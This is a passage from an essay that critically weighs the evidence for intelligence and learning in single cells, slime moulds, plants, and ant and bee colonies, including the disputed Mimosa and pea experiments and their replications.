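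A 1967 attempt to repeat the observation failed, but it used *Stentor coeruleus*, a related species that swims more readily. *Can Single Cells Learn*, in The Scientist, describes how Jeremy Gunawardena, a systems biologist at Harvard Medical School, returned to *S. roeseli*. In 2019 his group published a repeat that used video, with plastic beads instead of dye. Individual cells varied considerably, and many skipped a step. Across all the recordings, though, bending and cilia reversal tended to come before contraction, and detachment came after it. The results were consistent with a cell being equally likely to contract again or detach. *Perspectives on Principles of Cellular Behavior from the Biophysics of Protists* describes this behavior as "sequential logic".

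Trewavas goes much further and writes that *Stentor* uses "trial and error learning in constructing intentional behaviour". The 2019 result supports less than that. A cell would move to stronger responses as irritation continued, and so appear to judge its last attempt, if irritation simply built up some substance inside it and each response had a higher threshold than the one before. To show learning, a cell would have to deal with the next irritation better because it had been through the first. Jennings's observation that cells skip the mild responses comes close, but on its own it shows only that a cell stays roused for a while.

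### Habituation in Stentor

The strongest evidence of learning in any single cell comes from *S. coeruleus*, and it shows only the simplest kind of learning. The cell contracts into a ball when jolted, which protects it from predators but also stops it feeding. If mild jolts are repeated, it stops contracting. A harder jolt still makes it contract, so exhaustion alone does not explain the change.

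*A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, from a group at Harvard, measured this on a large scale. A solenoid tapped each dish from below 60 times, at intervals of one, two or three minutes. The cells then rested for between one and five hours before another 60 taps. The group tested 100 cells in each of the 12 combinations of interval and rest time, and recorded 144,000 responses. When the taps came a minute apart, a typical cell's probability of contracting halved after about 11 taps. After an hour's rest, it halved after about 36 per cent fewer taps. The average probability across the cells fell smoothly, but most individual cells changed quite suddenly.

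The cells habituated faster the second time, as animals do. After an hour they had regained only about 70 per cent of their original responsiveness, and this incomplete recovery could have explained the faster habituation. The group therefore compared how quickly the response was falling at moments when its level was the same in both series. If the cells had merely started the second series partway down the old curve, the two rates would have matched, but they did not. One of the paper's reviewers had suspected incomplete recovery and found this answer convincing. The cell seems to keep at least two traces, a short-lived one that lowers the response and a longer-lasting one that speeds up relearning.

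The biochemistry is less settled. *No Brain Required* (2026), UCSF's account of its own group's research, emphasises that *Stentor* uses molecular machinery like that of neurons. But the abstract of the group's paper, *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus* (2026), also reports that drugs blocking the production of new proteins sped up habituation in *Stentor*, contrary to their effects in animals. The group also found that a dividing cell passes the memory on to its daughter cells.

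Habituation clearly satisfies Stenhouse's phrase about variation within the individual's lifetime. It is more doubtful that the cell changes its rule because of results. In experiments from 1969, how much a cell habituated depended on the number and pattern of taps, not on how many times it contracted. The Harvard data are consistent with this, since cells that contracted more readily did not habituate sooner. The cell therefore seems to keep something like a count of the taps, with no sign that it registers its contractions as unnecessary.

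### The disputed conditioning of single cells

Associative learning would be stronger evidence, because a cell could learn a pairing of stimuli that its ancestors never encountered. In the 1950s the American psychologist Beatrice Gelber repeatedly lowered a wire into dishes of *Paramecium aurelia*, sometimes with bacteria on it as food. Afterwards the cells gathered around a clean wire more than untrained cells did. The psychologist Donald Jensen objected that the wire had left bacteria in the water and the cells were staying near food. Gelber disputed this, but most of the field sided with Jensen.

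*Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells* (Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, 2021) reexamined the criticisms of Gelber and argued for reinterpreting them. Samuel Gershman, a cognitive neuroscientist at Harvard, told The Scientist that the criticism stuck because it fitted what people already assumed about single cells. He may well be right, but that doesn't show the criticism was wrong. The paper is a good argument for repeating Gelber's experiments carefully, but it is not a replication.

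A 1979 study by Todd Hennessey and colleagues paired vibrations with electric shocks. *Paramecium* came to respond to the vibration alone, and the effect lasted 24 hours, according to *Neurons Are All You Need* (Alzagatiti, Glanzman and colleagues, 2026), a paper on artificial networks that first reviews memory in cells. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* objects that the experiment did not rule out pseudo-conditioning, in which shocks make a cell readier to react to anything. This objection seems to overlook a control in which Hennessey's group gave other cells the same number of vibrations and shocks over the same period, but at random times. The group concluded that pseudo-conditioning could not explain the whole effect. It may still explain part of it, and an independent repeat would help here as well.

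Newer evidence comes from *Amoeba proteus*, which normally crawls towards the negative pole of an electric field. In *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae* (2019), De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues combined the field with a peptide that attracts amoebae, placed on the positive side. When they later applied the field alone, many of the cells crawled towards the positive pole, and kept doing so for 44 minutes on average. A related species, *Metamoeba leningradensis*, behaved similarly. *Cell Motility and Cancer*, a review by the same group, reports that more than 700 cells were tracked.

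Those are good numbers for this field. The main worry is that contact with the peptide might alter an amoeba's response to electricity even when the two are not paired, in which case the pairing would not be the cause. *Associative Conditioning Is a Robust Systemic Behavior in Unicellular Organisms* (Carrasco-Pujante, Bringas and colleagues, 2021) extended the work by comparing species, but De la Fuente and several other members of the original team co-wrote it. Trewavas cites the amoebae and Gelber's *Paramecium* as cells that learn by association "like Pavlov's dogs", but he is treating as settled what a separate laboratory has yet to confirm.

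The newest claim, from 2026, is that *Stentor* can learn by association. Refractor's *Single-celled blob proves you don't need a brain to learn stuff* describes a preprint by Gershman and colleagues. Every 45 seconds, cells received a weak tap and, one second later, a strong one. During roughly the first ten pairs, the cells became more likely to contract at the weak tap, but this response faded with further pairs. Gershman takes the rise as a sign of association, and habituation could account for the fall. The rise might also be sensitisation, if strong taps make a cell more responsive regardless of their timing. The decisive comparison is with cells that receive the same number of weak and strong taps at unrelated times. Gershman told Refractor that there was no earlier evidence of associative learning in *Stentor*, and that the evidence from other single cells was controversial.

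### Spaced repetition in kidney cells

Students remember more when they spread out their revision than when they cram. In 2024 Nikolay Kukushkin and colleagues at New York University looked for a similar effect in human cells, including a laboratory line derived from embryonic kidney. They gave the cells a gene for a glowing protein, controlled by a switch called CREB that neurons use in forming long-term memories. They then exposed the cells to pulses of chemicals that activate the signals leading to CREB. Four three-minute pulses, ten minutes apart, made the cells glow more strongly and for longer than a single twelve-minute pulse. When the researchers blocked CREB, or an enzyme that acts before it, the advantage of spacing disappeared.

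This shows that the spacing effect does not need a network of neurons. It is much weaker evidence that kidney cells learn, because the "memory" is the activity of a gene that the experimenters added, and the glow does nothing for the cell. *Engineering Basal Cognition* (2026) similarly describes minimal genetic circuits for habituation, sensitisation and the spacing effect. If a few genes are enough, the spacing effect is a poor test of intelligence, though it may still help neuroscientists understand how memory works.

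### The slime mould in the maze

*Physarum polycephalum*, a yellow slime mould, is a single cell with millions of nuclei that can spread over 900 square centimetres. It has a fan-shaped front with a network of tubes behind it, and fluid streams back and forth through the tubes every few minutes. In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let one fill a small maze with food at two points. The cell withdrew from the dead ends and then from the longer routes, until a single tube ran along the shortest path between the two points. The researchers wrote of "a primitive intelligence". In *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of cognition in the species, Reid (2023) credits their short paper with starting two decades of research.

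The walls of the tubes contract rhythmically, and they do so faster near food, which draws fluid in that direction. Tubes that carry more fluid thicken, and tubes that carry less waste away. This alone can solve the maze, as a simplified version of a model by Atsushi Tero, Nakagaki and colleagues shows. Suppose that two tubes, of lengths L₁ and L₂, join the same two pieces of food, and that the cell drives a fixed total flow between them. The pressure difference Δp is the same for both tubes, and the flow through each is

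Q = D Δp / L

where D measures how easily fluid passes through the tube. Suppose also that flow builds a tube up, while all tubes decay at a constant rate a. Then

dD/dt = Q − aD = D (Δp/L − a)

so a tube grows while Δp/L is greater than a and shrinks when it is less. As the tubes widen, it takes less pressure to drive the same flow, and Δp falls until the shorter tube only just maintains itself, at Δp = aL₁. At that pressure the longer tube changes at the rate a(L₁/L₂ − 1), which is negative. If it is twice as long, it decays half as fast as a tube with no flow at all, and it eventually disappears. No part of the cell has measured either route or compared the two.

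The slime mould does make a decision in the maze by Reid's definition, which is selecting an option on the basis of characteristics that the organism can perceive. Reid also notes that in a leading model of decisions in brains, groups of neurons compete by building up activity until one crosses a threshold, much as the mould's tubes compete. If a blind competition among parts rules out choice in a slime mould, it may rule it out in people too. The tube model does show that solving a maze is weak evidence of intelligence, because the solution follows from the flow of fluid.

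The mould is also less reliable on harder problems. In a maze with more than 32,000 possible routes, it often built networks longer than necessary. Yet when Reid and a colleague then altered the maze, the mould always found a shortest path through the new version.

A better test of choice is based on a gambling problem. Reid and colleagues placed a mould between two strips with different amounts of food along them, so that it had to sample both before concentrating on one. They compared its behaviour with ten possible rules, from "keep going the same way" to the mathematically optimal strategy. The best match was a rule of intermediate complexity, in which the chance of exploring a strip is proportional to the number of rewards already found there. The mould's behaviour therefore depends on results, and it comes closer than any other single cell discussed here to selecting a response in the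 demanding sense, though the rule itself may well be inherited.

### Slime trails and bitter bridges

*Physarum* leaves a trail of slime and usually avoids places that already have one. To test whether this works as a memory, Reid and colleagues put food behind a U-shaped barrier, which traps an organism that heads straight for the smell. Moulds escaped the trap much more efficiently on clean agar jelly than on agar already covered with slime, where a mould could not distinguish its own trail. The trail acts as a memory outside the cell. In a later study, the trail helped in open and simple mazes but not in complicated ones, where a mould that had taken a wrong turning would not go back over its own slime.

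The mould also has a kind of internal memory. Audrey Dussutour and colleagues at Toulouse made moulds reach food by crossing an agar bridge that contained quinine or caffeine, both of which the mould avoids. Over five days the moulds hesitated less and less. Those used to quinine still avoided caffeine, and vice versa, which rules out tiredness and a general loss of sensitivity. Alzagatiti and colleagues note that the effect can last two days, and that moulds used to salt stayed tolerant through a month of dried-out dormancy.

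It is unclear how the mould stores its habituation. When a habituated mould fused with an untrained one, the merged cell crossed the bridge as if trained, even where it advanced from the untrained side. Reid argues that the untrained mould did not learn anything, because after fusion there is only one cell, with mixed contents. A later study found that the salt itself enters the cell and circulates there, and may be the memory. In another laboratory, moulds that met salt repeatedly avoided it *more*. The researchers suggested that more salt had built up in their moulds.

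The evidence that *Physarum* has a sense of time is better. Moulds exposed to cold, dry air once an hour slowed down each time. After three episodes, they slowed down at the fourth hour even though the air stayed warm and moist. The rhythm then faded, but a single cold spell six hours later brought it back. In *Anticipation of periodic events influences cell motility in amoeba proteus*, Mueller, Martin and colleagues (2026) report that a much smaller cell also anticipates regular events. Nobody has shown convincingly that *Physarum* learns by association. The one published claim involved low temperature, which changes how fast a mould moves and feeds, so the result has simpler explanations.

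### Which cells would be intelligent

Under the weak readings, every living cell is intelligent, even the kidney cells. If intelligence requires receptors and a stored trace that affects the response, *E. coli* and yeast qualify. *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives in aphids, may not, since Lyon's table lists only three signalling systems for it, compared with 459 for one strain of *E. coli*.

If intelligence requires an individual's response to change with experience in a way that passes the usual tests for habituation, only *Stentor* and *Physarum* qualify, and the evidence for *Physarum* is stronger with quinine and caffeine than with salt. If the individual must change its own rule for responding because of the results, no single cell has clearly qualified. The candidates are *Paramecium*, *Amoeba* and *Stentor*, and the best test for all three is a conditioning experiment with unpaired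 controls, run by a laboratory that did not make the original claim.

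## Plants

Plants respond to their surroundings in more ways than single cells do, and Trewavas's case for their intelligence is the best-known argument for the broad definition. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is adaptively variable behaviour during the lifetime of the individual.
2. A plant's behaviour is its response to signals, and this usually takes the form of growth or a change of shape.
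3. Individual plants vary these responses in ways that make survival more likely.
4. Therefore, plants are intelligent.

The conclusion follows, so any disagreement has to be about the premises.

### The premises

The first premise is Stenhouse's definition. Trewavas defends its use for plants, arguing that "adaptive", "survival", "lifetime" and "individual" apply to all organisms. This shows that plants can meet the definition, but not that the definition captures intelligence. Trewavas also argues from the Collins dictionary, which describes intelligence as the ability to perceive and understand meaning. If the meaning of dry soil is its importance for survival, then a plant that grows more root in dry soil has understood it. But this argument assumes that responding usefully amounts to understanding, which critics dispute.

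The second premise is more plausible. Rigid cell walls keep most plants from moving about, so they do by growing much of what animals do by moving. A root that grows into damp soil solves the same problem as an animal that walks to a pond. In *Plant Intelligence*, Trewavas (2016) adds that plants look passive mainly because they are slow and half of what they do happens underground. But the premise also covers growth in people, such as a muscle thickening in response to exercise. Trewavas also concedes in the 2026 paper that plant and animal behaviour are "strictly speaking" not comparable, which is awkward for a definition meant to cover both.

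For the third premise, Trewavas relies on work by the American plant ecologist Sonia Sultan, who raised seedlings from inbred lines of the weed *Polygonum cespitosum* in different conditions. Seedlings in dry soil grew far more root, and seedlings in shade grew larger, thinner leaves. Because the lines were inbred, these differences came from the environment, not genes. But each seedling was raised in only one set of conditions, so the results show that the species has a conditional rule for growth, not that any individual changed its behaviour.

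Shade avoidance is a better example, because a single plant can change its behaviour. Leaves absorb red light but reflect much of the far-red light, which has a slightly longer wavelength. A pigment called phytochrome switches between two forms depending on the ratio of red to far-red light. When neighbouring plants raise the proportion of far-red, the leaves make more of the growth hormone auxin, which travels to the stem and makes it lengthen. This can happen before the neighbours shade the plant, because the light they reflect sideways is enough to trigger it. Rosciglione points out that a stem that grows this fast is weaker and more vulnerable to drought, so the response helps the plant only when competition is coming. The plant anticipates shade much as *E. coli* anticipates the gut, using a link between signal and response that natural selection established. The third premise is therefore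 true if "vary" means "depend on the situation". The learning experiments address whether plants also vary their behaviour as a result of experience.

Calvo, Gagliano, Souza and Trewavas refined the argument in *Plants are intelligent, here's how* (2020). They describe intelligent behaviour as directed towards the goal of survival, and expect to see it more in the wild, where plants face competition and hardship, than in a greenhouse. They also stress that individual plants differ in intelligence, which is a useful addition because researchers can measure such differences and natural selection can act on them. But it is difficult to choose what to measure. In the 2016 overview, Trewavas uses seed number as a proxy for fitness and counts plants that cope with stress faster or with fewer resources as both fitter and more intelligent. If fitness is the measure, though, a plant that outlives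 its neighbours because its leaves taste bad is more intelligent than they are, and intelligent plants do better by definition.

### Roots that choose between patches

Nutrients are spread unevenly through soil. When half of a plant's roots are in soil rich in nitrate and the other half in poor soil, the plant usually grows more side roots in the rich half. Part of this response is local. In *Arabidopsis*, a protein in the tips of young side roots detects nitrate and carries the hormone auxin. When nitrate is scarce, the protein moves auxin out of the tip, which slows the root's growth. When nitrate is plentiful, the auxin stays and the root grows.

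The plant also coordinates roots growing in different patches of soil. Roots short of nitrogen release small peptides that travel up to the shoot in the sap. The leaves respond by sending other small proteins down to all the roots, but these increase nitrate uptake only in roots that have nitrate around them. Roots in a nitrate-rich patch therefore make up for the shortage in a poor one.

In 2016 Efrat Dener, Alex Kacelnik and Hagai Shemesh tested how pea plants respond to risk, which is closer to a decision. They divided each plant's roots between two pots with the same average supply of nutrients, steady in one and fluctuating in the other. When the average was low, the plants grew more root in the fluctuating pot, and when it was high, they grew more in the steady one. Theory predicts the same pattern in foraging animals, because an animal that would starve on the steady supply has little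 to lose by taking the risk.

However, the researchers warned that the result could arise without any mechanism for dealing with risk. If root growth at low levels rises with the square of the supply, a steady supply of 2 units gives 4 units of growth, while a supply that alternates between 1 and 3 gives an average of 5. If growth levels off at high concentrations, the steady supply gives more growth there. The shape of the growth curve could therefore produce the apparent choice, as the flow of fluid does in the slime mould's maze.

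### Counting touches and choosing hosts

The Venus flytrap catches insects between the two halves of a hinged leaf, each with a few trigger hairs. Bending a hair opens ion channels at its base and sends an electrical pulse across the trap. One touch has no visible effect, but a second within about half a minute shuts the trap in a fraction of a second. Trewavas reports that two touches close the trap and five start digestion, and in the 2016 overview treats the ability to count to five as a sign of intention.

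Flytraps count touches through calcium. In 2020 researchers in Japan gave flytraps a gene for a protein that glows in the presence of calcium. The first touch raised the calcium in the leaf, but not enough to close the trap, and the level then slowly fell. A second touch soon afterwards added to the remaining calcium and pushed it past the threshold. After the trap closes, a struggling insect sets off more pulses, which lead the plant to make the hormone jasmonate and then digestive enzymes. This is a short-term memory, and it keeps the trap from closing on every raindrop. It is poor evidence of intention, though, because a leaky bucket that tips over when full works the same way.

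The dodder seedling's search for a host involves more choice. In 2006 Justin Runyon, Mark Mescher and Consuelo De Moraes found that the seedlings grow towards the scent of tomato even when no tomato plant is there, and prefer tomato to wheat. Several chemicals in tomato scent attract them, and one in wheat scent repels them. In an earlier study, Colleen Kelly placed dodder shoots on hawthorns, some of which had received extra nutrients. The shoots were more likely to coil around the well-fed hawthorns, and did so before taking any food from them. This behaviour is closer to choosing a host for the food it is likely to provide than anything the flytrap does, although an inherited response to some chemical in the bark could explain it.

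Castiello reports similar flexibility in the tendrils of pea plants, which his group films in time lapse and analyses in three dimensions. Before the tendrils touch a support, they adjust how wide they open according to its thickness. They approach a thin support more slowly, as a human hand does with a small object. They also move differently when a second plant shares the pot. The group suspects that the roots detect the support and signal to the shoot. The results are striking, but they would be more convincing if other laboratories repeated them.

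### Wound signals

When a caterpillar bites an *Arabidopsis* leaf, the plant's undamaged leaves start preparing their defences within minutes. In 2018 Masatsugu Toyota, Simon Gilroy and colleagues worked out much of how this happens. Glutamate, which also carries signals between neurons, leaks from the damaged cells and binds to channel proteins related to the glutamate receptors in animal brains. The channels let calcium into the cells, and a wave of raised calcium spreads along the veins at about a millimetre per second. Leaves that the wave reaches make jasmonate, which switches on defence genes. In mutant plants without two of the channels, the wave mostly failed to reach other leaves.

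Rosciglione notes that there is no serious dispute about the phenomenon, only about whether to call it cognition. The system has receptors, uses their signals and coordinates the whole plant, so it passes several of the stronger tests for the broad definition. However, it does not compare possible responses, and no one has shown that the plant adjusts the system according to how well it has worked. Rosciglione therefore classes it as integrated information processing that is not, by itself, cognition.

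### Memory without learning

Trewavas holds that learning and memory are the basis of all intelligence, and that memory requires prior learning. If so, every lasting trace in a plant is evidence of learning, and plants have many such traces.

Many plants will not flower until they have been through weeks of cold, a requirement called vernalisation. In *Arabidopsis*, the gene *FLC* makes a protein that blocks flowering. During the cold, chemical marks build up on the proteins that package this gene and shut it down one cell at a time, so a longer winter leaves the gene off in more cells. The marks survive cell division and serve as a record of winter, so the plant can flower in spring, long after the cold has gone. The gene is active again in the next generation of seeds.

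Priming is another example. After an attack by an insect or a disease, a plant's defence genes stay easier to switch on, so the plant responds faster and more strongly to the next attack. Some effects reach the offspring. In his 2024 answer to critics, Trewavas counts more than 60 reports of plants passing on the effects of their conditions, for between one and nine generations. He calls this memory too, but a change in the offspring is not behaviour that varies within an individual's lifetime.

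A table in Rosciglione's 2026 review sorts these phenomena by how good the evidence is and what it supports. Vernalisation, seed dormancy and priming are well established. The table describes vernalisation as developmental or physiological memory, which doesn't imply cognition. Priming is compatible with a minimal kind of memory but doesn't establish cognition. The Mimosa experiments could be evidence of minimal learning if researchers can exclude physiological explanations. The evidence for associative learning in peas is insufficient.

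This division seems right. Trewavas prefers a definition of learning compiled from 58 published ones, the processing of information derived from experience to update the properties of a system, which is broad enough to include a suntan. Vernalisation records the individual plant's own past, but it is a fixed rule for responding to cold, like the methylation of *E. coli*'s receptors. The plant would follow the same rule even if flowering in spring were disastrous.

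### The falling Mimosas

*Mimosa pudica*, the sensitive plant, folds its leaves within seconds when something touches or shakes it. Folding probably protects the leaves from grazing animals, but it can cut photosynthesis by up to 40 per cent, so a plant would gain by ignoring harmless disturbances. *Experience teaches plants to learn faster and forget slower in environments where it matters* (Gagliano, Renton and colleagues, 2014) tested whether the plant can learn to ignore them.

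Researchers put each potted plant in a holder that slid down a rail and fell 15 centimetres onto foam. In one day, 56 plants went through seven series of 60 drops. Half had spent the previous several days in dim light and half in bright light. At first the leaves closed. Some began to reopen after four to six drops, and by the end of the training they were staying open. The plants in dim light, where losing photosynthesis does the most harm, reopened their leaves faster and more fully, as the researchers had predicted.

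To check that the plants were not exhausted, the group shook them for five seconds, and the leaves closed. Ten minutes later, after 60 more drops, the leaves were as open as before the shaking. Six days later the plants in dim light responded to the drops much as they had at the end of training, while the response of those in bright light had declined by 23 per cent. The group reported that some plants still showed the effect after 28 days.

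The psychologist Robert Biegler argued that the plants might have been fatigued and that the study had left out several standard criteria for habituation. In *Plants learn and remember* (2017), Gagliano, Abramson and Depczynski replied that they had never meant to test every criterion, that earlier work had covered some of those left out, and that exhausted leaves could not have closed when shaken.

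The last point rules out complete exhaustion but not partial fatigue, because a tired leaf might ignore a drop and still close at a stronger jolt. In animal experiments, a stimulus like the shaking also usually brings back the response to the original one, but here it didn't. According to the 2017 reply, the plants responded again to the drops and so must still have been able to feel them. But in the 2014 measurements, the leaves were open at the end of the drops, as they would also have been if the plants had stopped sensing the falls.

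The long-term results are weaker than they are usually reported to be. The group measured the leaves only at the end of each series of 60 drops, and conceded that the plants might have habituated again during the retest on day six, although some reopened their leaves after only two or three drops. The claim about 28 days depends partly on eight trained plants that were moved from dim to bright light. The group found that their response afterwards did not differ significantly from their response at the end of training, but it did not differ significantly from their response to the first series either. The plants moved from bright to dim light kept their leaves more open than before, but dim light has that effect on *Mimosa* anyway. *Mimosa* probably habituates over the course of a day, but it is much less certain that it remembers for a month.

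### The pea experiment and its replication

Researchers have looked for learning by association in plants since the 1960s. *Debunking a myth*, a critique of claims about plant consciousness, cites a review by Adelman that found mixed results and reported that none of the positive ones had been replicated.

Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*, reported the first result to attract wide attention. They grew pea seedlings in the dark inside Y-shaped tubes. Three times a day for three days, a small fan blew down one arm for 90 minutes. A blue light came on an hour after the fan started and stayed on for an hour. The light was in the same arm as the fan for some seedlings and in the opposite arm for others. It changed arms between sessions, so only the fan predicted where it would be. On the fourth day, as the seedlings reached the fork, some got the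 fan without the light and the rest got neither.

All 19 seedlings without the fan grew into the arm where the light had last appeared. Of the seedlings trained with the fan and light on the same side, 62 per cent grew towards the fan. Of those trained with the fan and light on opposite sides, 69 per cent grew away from the fan. In a second experiment, this possible learning effect appeared when the seedlings were trained during their daytime but not during their evening or night. The group attributed the difference to the plants' internal clock.

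The two percentages come from 13 seedlings each, so 17 of 26 seedlings grew in the predicted direction. Seedlings growing at random would do at least that well about one time in 12. The result therefore depends heavily on the contrast with the controls, which all grew towards the last light. The results would look much the same if the fan merely disturbed the seedlings' growth towards light, so that they grew into either arm at random.

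Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the experiment with 203 seedlings in the four main conditions, compared with 73 in the original work. An observer who took no other part in the experiment scored the results without knowing how each plant had been treated. Markel also added control groups to test whether the fan interferes with growth towards light, and found no significant sign that it does. In the main test, seedlings with the fan did not differ significantly from seedlings without it, whether the fan had signalled light on its own side (p = 0.34) or on the other side (p = 0.39). Markel excluded about 40 per cent of the plants because they grew too fast or too slowly. Control seedlings had always grown towards the last light in the 2016 experiment, but in Markel's they did so only slightly more often than chance.

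Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020) focused on this last result in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*. Pavlov's dogs could learn about the metronome only because food reliably made them salivate. If light did not reliably draw the seedlings in Markel's set-up, they had nothing to associate with the fan. The group suspected stray light, because Markel had used a 1.5-square-metre cabinet, while they had spaced their mazes about 20 centimetres apart in a 5.3-square-metre dark room.

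Markel (2020), in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, accepted that the weak response to light made learning harder to detect, but argued that the perfect response in the 2016 study was the surprising result. Experiments on growth towards light usually expose plants from one side for three hours or more, and *Arabidopsis* seedlings have barely begun to bend after one hour. In the mazes, the light also came mostly from above. Markel compared images of the two set-ups and concluded that the cameras caused most of the apparent difference in background light, though the closer spacing added some light.

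Gagliano's group is right that Markel's experiment cannot show that peas are unable to learn. But the original claim depends on seedlings always growing towards where light last appeared, and Markel could not reproduce that with the same light intensity and training schedule. Markel used a different variety of pea because the original was unavailable, and this might matter. The 2016 result is better treated as unconfirmed until another laboratory reproduces the reliable light response and then the effect of the fan. FORRT's *Learning by Association in Plants*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists only Markel's attempt and records it as a failure. Calvo's laboratory in Murcia set out to repeat the study with seeds from the original group, using time-lapse filming because the opaque mazes hide how the seedlings grow. Rosciglione mentions further replications, but in 2026 still describes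 the finding as not robustly replicated.

### Whether a plant is one individual

Richard Firn, a biologist at the University of York, raised a different objection in 2004. The definition refers to an individual's behaviour, but a plant consists of repeated parts, such as buds, leaves and root tips, that respond largely on their own. Twenty pieces cut from one willow can grow into twenty willows. Firn argued that it is a mistake to credit the whole plant with intelligence when its parts do the responding.

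*The plant body as a network of semi-autonomous agents* accepts much of this description but draws the opposite conclusion. It treats a plant as a group of agents and regards their lack of central control as an advantage. Trewavas replies that natural selection determines what counts as the individual, and that buds and roots respond to local signals in the context of the whole plant. His example is the cambium, the layer of dividing cells that makes wood, which he thinks steers resources towards the more productive branches. *Understanding interdisciplinary perspectives of plant intelligence* adds that biologists can count everything that grew from one seed as one individual, and that some plants distinguish their own roots from those of others.

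The nitrate signals are probably the best answer to Firn, because roots in one patch respond to the state of roots in another, which is coordination by the plant as a whole. His objection still has force in some cases. Each trap on a Venus flytrap counts its own touches, independently of the others. Gagliano's group averaged three leaves from each *Mimosa*, so their results don't show whether the plant habituated as a whole or each leaf did so separately. Training a single leaf and testing the others could show which.

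### Whether the vocabulary adds anything

In 2007, 36 scientists objected to plant neurobiology, arguing that plants have no neurons, synapses or brains, and that borrowing such words causes confusion without improving understanding. Robinson, Draguhn and Taiz (2020), in *Plant "intelligence" changes nothing*, accept that plants are intelligent in the loose sense that phones are smart. They blame some of the confusion on ecologists' use of the word "strategy" as shorthand for plant behaviour shaped by natural selection, which some readers take literally.

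In his answer, Trewavas reports that he wrote to most of the signatories of the protest letter and received four replies. Two dismissed the affair as a passing spat, and two took plant neurobiology for another *Secret Life of Plants*. This may be a fair complaint about the letter, but it does not address the argument. More relevantly, he repeats the plant physiologist Peter Minorsky's point that a leading textbook co-written by Taiz did not mention electrical impulses in plants until 2015, a century after their discovery. Comparing plants with animals might have corrected this omission sooner.

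Rosciglione sensibly suggests keeping a borrowed term only if it leads to predictions that the established terms do not. "Habituation" meets this test, because Gagliano's group used the concept to decide which experiments to run on *Mimosa* and which results would count against their claim. It is much harder to name an experiment that needed the word "intelligence". Biologists explained the flytrap, the nitrate signals and the wound response in terms of hormones, ion channels and calcium. By Carnap's standard, a new definition should lead to discoveries, and in plant science the narrower terms have so far led to most of the discoveries.

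### The dispute over historical quotations

In 2024 the historian of science Sharon Kingsland and Taiz accused defenders of plant intelligence of misusing eminent scientists of the past. Trewavas quotes them as finding "a consistent pattern of distortion", including fake and altered quotations.

One example is a sentence Trewavas had attributed to Darwin, in which intelligence depends on how efficiently a species does what it needs to do to survive. Trewavas answers that the sentence accurately summarizes Darwin's view, that he only got the date wrong, and that whether Darwin wrote it "is irrelevant to me". But an accurate summary of Darwin's view should not be presented as his own sentence if he didn't write it.

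A second example is the geneticist Barbara McClintock, who wondered in her Nobel lecture how a cell uses its knowledge of itself in a "thoughtful" manner. McClintock put that word in quotation marks, which Trewavas had left out, and he had sometimes written "organism" for "cell". He defends the substitution by citing McClintock's biographer, Evelyn Fox Keller, who reports that McClintock regarded cells as organisms.

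Trewavas's own papers give some support to the charge. The 2016 overview quotes the plant physiologists Frits Went and Kenneth Thimann as writing that plants "appear to exhibit a sort of intelligence" in their growth movements. The 2024 rebuttal quotes the same passage as "exhibit a kind of intelligence", without the cautious "appear to".

None of this affects the evidence about roots or flytraps, and Trewavas says that he does not depend on historical figures. He also fairly complains that Kingsland and Taiz never define intelligence. But the historical sources matter to the definition, and the best-documented one supports him less than he suggests. In his 1881 book on earthworms, Darwin described how worms usually drag leaves into their burrows by the pointed end, and concluded that they have some intelligence. He mentioned plants in the same discussion as an example of how hard it is to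 judge whether intelligence is involved.

Darwin also reported Romanes's condition that people can safely infer intelligence only when an individual profits from its own experience. In the 2026 paper, Trewavas restates this as a requirement that the behaviour bring some profit, meaning improved survival. Shade avoidance and the flytrap's counting meet Trewavas's requirement. Under Romanes's condition, the case for plants would rest mainly on *Mimosa*.

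## Colonies and other groups

Firn worried that responses made by a plant's parts were being credited to the whole plant. The worry is greater for a colony, because ants and bees move about separately and each has a brain. When it rains on a crowd, many people open umbrellas, but each person responds to the rain separately. For a group to sense something, what one member detects has to affect the others. For it to process information, the outcome has to depend on how the members' signals combine, not on one member who worked out the answer. Trail-laying ants and swarming bees pass this test.

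### How ants find the shorter route

Many ants mark their path with a pheromone, a chemical that other ants can smell, and tend to follow the path that smells stronger. In 1989 Simon Goss, Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues in Brussels connected a nest of Argentine ants to food by a bridge with two branches, one twice as long as the other. The first ants took either branch about equally often. In most trials, nearly all the ants were soon using the short one.

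Argentine ants lay pheromone on the way to food and on the way back. When a short branch and a long branch lead to the same food, the ants that happen to take the short one arrive first. When they turn for home, only the short branch has a trail at that end, so most of them take it again and add to the trail. By the time ants on the long branch arrive, the short branch already smells stronger, though no ant has compared the lengths.

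In a follow-up with two equal branches, the choices fitted a simple rule. If A ants have taken one branch and B the other, the next ant takes the first branch with probability

P = (20 + A)² / [(20 + A)² + (20 + B)²]

After 80 ants have taken one branch and 20 the other, the probability P that the next ant takes the leading branch is 100²/(100² + 40²), or 0.86. This is higher than the branch's 80 per cent share of the traffic so far, so its lead grows.

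The same feedback can preserve a mistake. When the researchers added the short branch half an hour late, the Argentine ants usually kept to the long one, because their pheromone evaporated too slowly for them to switch. If ants add pheromone at a rate φ and a fraction ρ of it evaporates each minute, the trail settles at a strength of φ/ρ, and it fades if the ants abandon it. The slime mould's tube equation has the same form. Black garden ants did switch in a similar experiment, because individuals often made a U-turn when a branch led them away from their goal. Fast evaporation matters more in computer algorithms modelled on ant trails.

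### How a swarm of bees chooses a home

When a honeybee colony divides, the old queen leaves with thousands of workers, who hang in a cluster from a branch while a few hundred scouts look for a cavity. A scout that finds one returns and performs a waggle dance, with the angle and duration indicating the site's direction and distance. The better the site, the more vigorously the scout dances. Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the site and may dance for it too. Dancers eventually stop however good their site is, so news of poor sites gradually dies out, as *The neglected bee trees* explains. Most bees in the swarm never visit any site, and *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study* notes that most scouts visit only one.

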